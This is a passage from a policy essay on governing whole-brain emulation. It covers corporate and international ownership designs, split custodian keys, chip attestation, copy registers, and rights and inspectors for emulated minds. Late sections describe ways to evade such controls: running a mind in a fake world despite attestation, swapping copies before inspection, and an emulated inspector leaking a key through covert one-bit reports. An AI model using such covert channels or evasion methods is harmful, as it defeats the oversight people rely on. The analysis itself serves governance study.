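The best precedent is the breakup of AT&T, which owned most local telephone networks in America, the main long-distance lines and the company that made its equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and at the start of 1984 AT&T handed its local networks to seven new regional companies. Rival long-distance firms could then reach customers on more equal terms, and prices fell. But the separation did not last. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven regional companies to three, and one of them had bought AT&T and taken its name.

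Separate ownership of the scanning, software and computer companies would force a plotter to find more accomplices. If each company had an independent 10% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all three would join would be 0.1%. Once the software company had stored a few capable minds, the plotter would no longer need the scanners, and the chance would rise to 1%. If the computer company could read the minds it was running, it could act alone, and the chance would return to 10%. The separation between the software and computer companies therefore matters most, and it needs both technical and legal protection.

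This design does little to restrain the host government, which would license and regulate all three companies and could order them to work together in an emergency. A foreign rival could also ignore that government's rules.

### A company bound to a mission

A board can struggle to remove a popular chief executive, as happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how employees revolted and investors demanded his return. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

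OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. At an emulation company, the staff might be copies who could not resign. Neither a board that dismissed its chief executive nor a chief executive who defied the board would then have to fear a walkout, so the outcome would depend on whom the infrastructure's operators obeyed.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. A foundation committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Still, chief executive Sam Altman or his designee decides for the company whether a model is safe enough, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the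 company's board. The committee's chair does not, which makes him more independent.

Anthropic gives more power to outsiders. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

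*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says that when the trust fills one particular seat of its four, a committee of the board can reject the choice and let employees decide. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Losing one seat would turn the trust's four-to-three majority into a minority, which may be why Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

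Vacancies matter too. In early October, before the share sale, one of the trust's seats was empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the chief executive could break ties. According to the same post, the agreement governing the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how easily someone could dissolve it. The trust should have more power once most of the founders have left, but that offers little protection against a founder who misuses the company before then.

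Employee votes would be risky at an emulation company. If emulated workers could vote, managers could win any ballot by starting more copies of loyal workers. If only living employees could vote, the electorate would shrink as copies replaced them, until a few executives held all the votes.

Eon Systems, the startup behind the virtual fly, is also a public benefit corporation. That status gives its directors some freedom to put safety above profit, but it does not create a trust or foundation that could overrule them. The directors must consider the people its conduct affects, who might one day include emulations. But under Delaware law, which governs most such companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

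No charter can protect a company from its own government, and none of these arrangements binds a competitor.

### Open development

If researchers published the functional model and the scanning methods, no single owner could control them. Outsiders could also check the work, as critics did after Eon Systems explained how its virtual fly worked.

But publication can help a rival more than the publisher expects. On August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, a partly technical account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported the release. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he wanted to justify the project's cost and set limits on what its scientists could discuss in public. He thought the Soviets would learn little from the report.

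The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves removed a reference to an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

The Smyth Report came from a secret project that chose what to reveal, so it is only a rough guide to research that is open throughout. It does show that an owner cannot take back what it has published. Openness would be even riskier if the computers that run emulations were easy to break into, as Eckersley and Sandberg warned. No project should publish the brain scans.

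Open software would also not change who owns the computers. If a complete functional model appeared online tomorrow, the five largest American chip owners could use it on a far larger scale than anyone else. A university could study the model but could not afford to run even one human emulation.

### One project or several

Supporters of a single project want to avoid a race in which competitors skip safety work to stay ahead, while supporters of several projects worry more about what one project could do if nobody else could match it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this disagreement for human-level AI. It tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

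Today's AI companies are the closest precedent for having several competing projects, and their record is mixed. They have published safety commitments and appointed independent directors, which fits Forethought's point that competitors may also try to outdo each other on safety. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to help build better AI, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

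Competition between emulation projects could be just as harmful, and emulated people might be the first to suffer. A project that feared losing its lead might not stop to check whether a confused copy was in pain. A single project would have more time to check, although it might still hurry if a foreign project was close behind. Forethought points out that a merger in the West could prompt China to merge its own projects, so having one Western project might not reduce competition with China.

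Competitors have the knowledge to spot misconduct and a motive to expose it. This argument about outside scrutiny is stronger for emulation than for AI, because so few people work on emulation that a single project could hire most of those who understood it well enough to notice a hidden workforce or a secretly altered mind. A single project would probably also work more closely with its government than any one of several projects would.

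Access to cheap services is less important. Forethought fears that a single AI project would have little reason to sell its best systems widely, which would leave everyone else weaker. If one project controlled all emulated labor, the public would lose less, because people could still buy the same work from ordinary AI. The greater harm would be to people who wanted to be emulated in order to survive, since one owner would decide whom to scan.

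Concentrating the infrastructure in a single project could make it more or less secure. A single project has fewer systems to protect and can spend more on each, but it is also a more tempting target. With emulation, a single break-in could also expose every person the project had scanned. If there were several projects, a thief would have more places to try but would find fewer minds in each.

Sustaining several independent projects also takes enough money to support them all. Forethought reasons that a second AI project can enter the market if total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing the technology. Emulation is far from meeting that condition, because at present chip prices a copy would cost far more to run than it could earn. Even one project would need a government or a very rich backer, and several could last only if several backers were willing to lose money.

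Much of the disagreement is about whether other projects could stop one that plotters had captured. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of capture, and nobody could stop a captured project that had no rivals. With four independent projects, the chance that plotters capture at least one rises to about 34%. Four projects are then as dangerous as one if the remaining projects would stop a captured one about 71% of the time, and safer if they would succeed more often.

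With today's distribution of chips, the other projects would have a reasonable chance of resisting a captured one. A captured Google could run about 250 copies, while the other four large American owners could together run about 450 if they also had working emulations. But the four would need to notice the plot and act together, and one government has authority over all five companies. A president who took over the whole industry would face no opposition from rival owners.

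Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project trains the basic AI models and private companies adapt and sell them. For emulation, a central body could scan volunteers and test the functional model, while operators in different countries ran the copies. The central body would not sell labor or run its own workforce. Outsiders would still have to check that it was not keeping extra copies.

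### How the designs compare

The table rates how well each design would protect against each threat. The ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried any of these designs on human emulations.

| Design | Host government seizes it | Managers take control | Largest member dominates | Outside rival ignores the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Partial: sites in many countries, but one site may hold the files | Poor: few outsiders could check its work | Good, if votes do not follow money | Partial: a secret scanning plant stands out, secret copies may not |
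| Consortium | Partial: other members can shut down the machines | Partial: member governments watch them and each other | Partial: major decisions need other members | Partial: members can refuse to trade |
| Utility with separate owners | Poor: one government regulates every part | Good, while the parts stay separate | Poor: the computer owner gains the most power | Poor |
| Company bound to a mission | Poor | Partial: outsiders may choose the directors | Partial: depends on the founders' votes | Poor |
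| Open development | Partial: others have the software, but the government can take the computers | Partial: others can check the work | Poor: the largest computer owner gains the most | Poor: the rival gets the software free |
| Several competing projects | Poor in one country, partial across several | Good, if the others can stop a captured project | Partial, until one pulls far ahead | Partial: more projects can respond, but each is smaller |

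Seizure by the host government is the hardest threat to guard against, and no design is rated as more than partial protection. The designs that protect best put machines in several countries, which makes a consortium the most promising choice for the first years, when emulation would need public money anyway and a few governments could share the cost. Its main weakness is that the United States has most of the chips and might prefer to proceed alone.

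If copies became cheap enough for several operators to cover their costs, competition would offer more protection than a consortium's voting rules. Intelsat went from a shared near-monopoly to one competitor among many over 37 years, starting with a promise in the 1964 agreement to renegotiate the terms. An emulation consortium would need a similar promise with a fixed date, and its members would have to agree on it before any of them had a workforce of copies.

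## Splitting control over running copies

An engineer with the right passwords can start a copy without asking anyone, even if a consortium formally owns every machine. Some measures limit operators directly, whoever owns the machines. Custodians could each hold part of the keys to stored minds, chips could report what they are running, and governments could keep registers of copies and large computing clusters. The emulated people could also have rights.

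### Dividing the keys

An operator cannot run an encrypted mind without the key to its file. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to split a key among n people so that any k of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. If two people must agree, the key can be the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. Together they can draw the line and find the key. One person alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require five people, the designer uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

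Once five custodians rebuild a key, however, whoever runs the computer could keep it and never ask them again. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an alternative in which chips start a large job only after all parties have signed it. Each signature covers one job, so nobody gets a reusable key, and a similar scheme could accept any five signatures out of seven. They compare the idea to nuclear weapon locks that more than one authorized person must open. They call it speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it.

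Suppose there are seven custodians and five must agree. If each is independently corrupt with probability p, the chance that at least five are corrupt is

21p^5(1 − p)^2 + 7p^6(1 − p) + p^7

At p = 0.1 this is about 0.02%, or one in 5,700. A single custodian would be corrupt one time in ten.

This result depends heavily on the custodians being independent. Suppose three of them work for one company, two for a second and two for a third. Each company has a 10% chance of joining a plot, and its staff follow. Each custodian still has a 10% chance of being corrupt, but the plotters now need only the largest company and one of the others. The chance of that is 1.9%, more than a hundred times higher than with independent custodians. If all seven have the same employer, the chance is 10%, and the six extra custodians add no protection. The same could be true if the custodians were seven copies of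 one trusted person.

Someone could also threaten all the custodians at once. If a government arrests all seven and each has an even chance of giving in, it gets five approvals 23% of the time, or 85% of the time if each has an 80% chance. Custodians who live in different countries would be harder to threaten together.

The five-of-seven rule also lets any three custodians block legitimate work. The table assumes that each custodian has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of refusing an honest request or being unreachable.

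| Approvals needed, out of seven | Chance that enough custodians are corrupt | Chance that an honest request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Custodians might also withhold approval to get money or a change of policy. Sastry and colleagues point out that a shared start switch stops people from acting alone, but gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. Custodians also need to know enough about a job to judge it, but those details may be secret.

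It would make sense to set different thresholds for different actions. Two custodians might be enough to pause a copy, since plotters can act fast and a short pause does little lasting harm. Starting a copy could require five, and deleting or editing a mind could require six. Custodians could not vote on every one-hour task, so they would have to approve work in batches, such as 50 copies of one saved state for a week. They would also need a way to check that the operator stayed within the limit.

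### Chips that report what they run

Hardware attestation could provide that check. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains, the hardware holds a signing key that nobody can extract. It measures the software it is running and signs a report that ties the measurement to that machine. A custodian could compare the report with the approved program before signing anything, without trusting the operator.

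A running copy changes as it learns, so a single measurement at the start is not enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on publicly released AI models, notes that hardware can also guarantee "state continuity" and prevent covert copying. One way to guarantee continuity is a counter that only goes up, which stops the chip from loading an older state. An operator could not secretly reset an emulation on such chips. This may be the most valuable protection hardware can offer, because much of an operator's power over an emulation that refuses a request comes from being able to reset it and ask again.

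Attestation does not verify what the emulation is told, so an operator could put an unedited mind in a fake world and every signed report would still be accurate.

Present AI chips fall well short of this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use, and that the H100's protected mode does not fully protect against well-resourced attackers. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, the H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for debugging and would be weak against a hostile operator. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than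 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype.

Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers started now, the hardware would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well before Schons's hopeful date for a human emulation. But a common standard is feasible mainly because so few firms make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the work would take.

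Outside sensors might be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip, recorded its permitted work and fitted a model that flags anything different. The model caught nearly all hidden AI training, usually within seconds, even when it was mixed in with permitted work. But the method can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recording. An unauthorized emulation would also probably draw current much like an authorized one. A sensor might therefore help inspectors count copies, but not identify whose minds were running.

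### Registers and computing reports

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds one can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms controlling several key steps. As long as a running copy of a mind needs 20,000 chips, it is much easier to govern than a stolen mind, which is as hard to govern as any other file.

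This would change if copies needed less hardware. Sastry and colleagues accept that computing rules cannot reliably govern systems that run on little hardware, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. An emulation distilled to run on 33 chips might be exempt.

A public register could list every running copy, with a digital fingerprint of its saved state, its location and the custodians' approval. Using fingerprints instead of names would give the emulated people some privacy. Inspectors would compare the register with the copies actually running on the machines. Suppose a site the size of Colossus 2 runs 55 copies, five of them unregistered. Inspectors who check 10 copies at random have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the five, and a 91% chance if they check 20.

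Inspections have to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes an American bill for requiring only "periodic" inspections, since people could move illegal chips before the auditors arrive. Emulations are even easier to hide, because an operator could replace an unregistered copy with a registered one in about 40 seconds. Inspectors would therefore need to check tamper-evident logs as well as what is running when they arrive.

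A 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but Ansari notes that a new order revoked it in January 2025. The threshold was equivalent to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips at their advertised speed, so a site could have run two emulations without having to report them. The European Union's threshold counts the computing used to train a model, which fits emulations badly because a scanned brain is not trained. Ansari adds that neither these rules nor Britain's voluntary system included an independent technical check on what companies reported.

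Chip tracking is closer to becoming law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, which would require the location of advanced chips to be verified through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defense act. The semiconductor industry's association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them.

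A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that such checks, backed by physical inspections, would be feasible and useful but have significant shortcomings. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

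The bill would do little about an emulation project in the United States, because the version Rehman quotes applies to chips in foreign countries. A central record of where each exported chip is and who uses it would be optional, and knowing a chip's location does not reveal what it is running.

Better oversight could also concentrate power. Sastry and colleagues warn that attackers could take over remote kill switches, companies could capture the regulator, and governments could use control over computing to suppress dissent. In early 2024 they thought control over computation was fairly widely distributed, although chip production was not. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated since then. A regulator that could start and stop every emulation would be the most powerful operator, so its keys would also need to be divided.

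### Rights for the emulated people

Custodians and inspectors may not notice abuse, or may not care. An emulation would be better protected if it owned its file, had guaranteed running time and a private channel to a court, and could refuse to be copied.

Hanson has the most confidence in property and contracts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he notes that farmers have long risked starving if their land produced too little, and that property rights and trade let them coexist without sharing values. Besides agreeing on terms before a copy exists, emulations would need property rights to keep others from enslaving them, and Hanson thinks applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little more.

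This works only if the person can refuse a bad deal and afford to live without it. If running a copy costs $55,000 an hour, hardly anyone could. Even one guaranteed hour a month, enough to talk to a lawyer, would cost $660,000 a year. If a copy needed only 33 chips, the same guarantee would cost about $1,100 a year.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman make tentative proposals that rely less on contracts. They think a digital mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but that consent is not enough, because an unusually compliant person might agree to so much copying that the copies became an "enormous exploited underclass". They suggest an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, with the power to monitor privately owned computers. They would also regulate the creation of new minds or change the rule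 of one person, one vote, since someone could otherwise mass-produce voters.

One proposal for protecting minds from harmful editing is to let an earlier saved state observe the edited version and veto the change. But an operator could keep resetting the earlier state until it agreed. The earlier state's first answer should therefore be final, and go straight to a court or an outside register that the operator cannot change.

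Bostrom and Shulman also want developers to store the final states of the most advanced AI systems, so that someone could revive them later. For emulations, this would also preserve witnesses, since a court could restart a copy that the operator had shut down for objecting and hear its testimony.

Ownership of the file is harder to arrange. If 250 copies of one person are running, each has a claim to the original file, and one of them might sell it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could share rights and responsibilities. They add that the law might have to stop copies from selling valuable skills that someone else paid to develop.

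Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, reject ownership of AI models that represent a particular person's mind, and would instead give that person rights to inspect, correct, move and delete the model. That seems right for a model that is only a representation. The same rights over an emulation would have to belong to the emulated person, because a relative with the right to delete the file would have the right to end a life.

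### What the law says now

Current law gives emulations very little protection. European data protection law includes many of the rights that Bonagiri and colleagues want, but it does not cover dead people's data, and present scanning methods kill the person. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but both define it as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. That definition fits brain-wave recordings from a headset much better than a map of preserved tissue.

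Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Unless a court decides that a copied human brain is not artificial intelligence, an emulation in those states probably could not own its file, sign a contract or sue, so Hanson's solution would not be available to it. But these laws may also make it harder for a ruler to fill a court or an electorate with copies.

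Someone about to be scanned could try to leave the file to a trust, with human trustees who had to act in the emulation's interests. The trustees could go to court on the emulation's behalf, but they would need a way to talk to it that the operator could not block or fake.

### Who could make an operator obey

A government can enforce these rules against a company by sending in the police or cutting off the electricity. If the government is the operator, its own courts may be unable or unwilling to stop it, and pressure would have to come from other countries.

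Shulman proposes joint inspection teams, made up of regularly reset copies from each side of a treaty, that could tell the countries involved when a government was breaking the rules. An open-source program would protect the inspectors from tampering, and they would jointly check what its cameras and other sensors showed. Their messages would be public and short enough to leave little room for hidden codes. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar inspector that would search private computers, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories of the inspection.

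An inspector who sends only one yes-or-no report a day could still leak a 256-bit encryption key in under nine months, if each fresh copy knew which bit to send next. The host country could prevent this by changing its keys more often. A hidden flaw in the inspector is a more serious problem. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the inspector and the more skilled side check it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build one that is good enough.

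Six emulated inspectors on duty around the clock would cost about $2.9 billion a year. Ordinary AI could probably do much of the work for far less. Either kind of inspector would have to run on computers that the host government could not secretly alter, and that hardware is still missing.

Expiring licenses could put pressure on a government without anyone entering the country. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator keeps renewing a digital license. If custodians abroad controlled the renewals, they could let the licenses lapse after a coup. A 30-day license would be too slow, since the Kapp Putsch was over in 108 hours. A one-day license might work in time, but then a broken connection or three custodians who refused to renew could stop every lawful emulation within a day. Chips already in use without this hardware would keep running.
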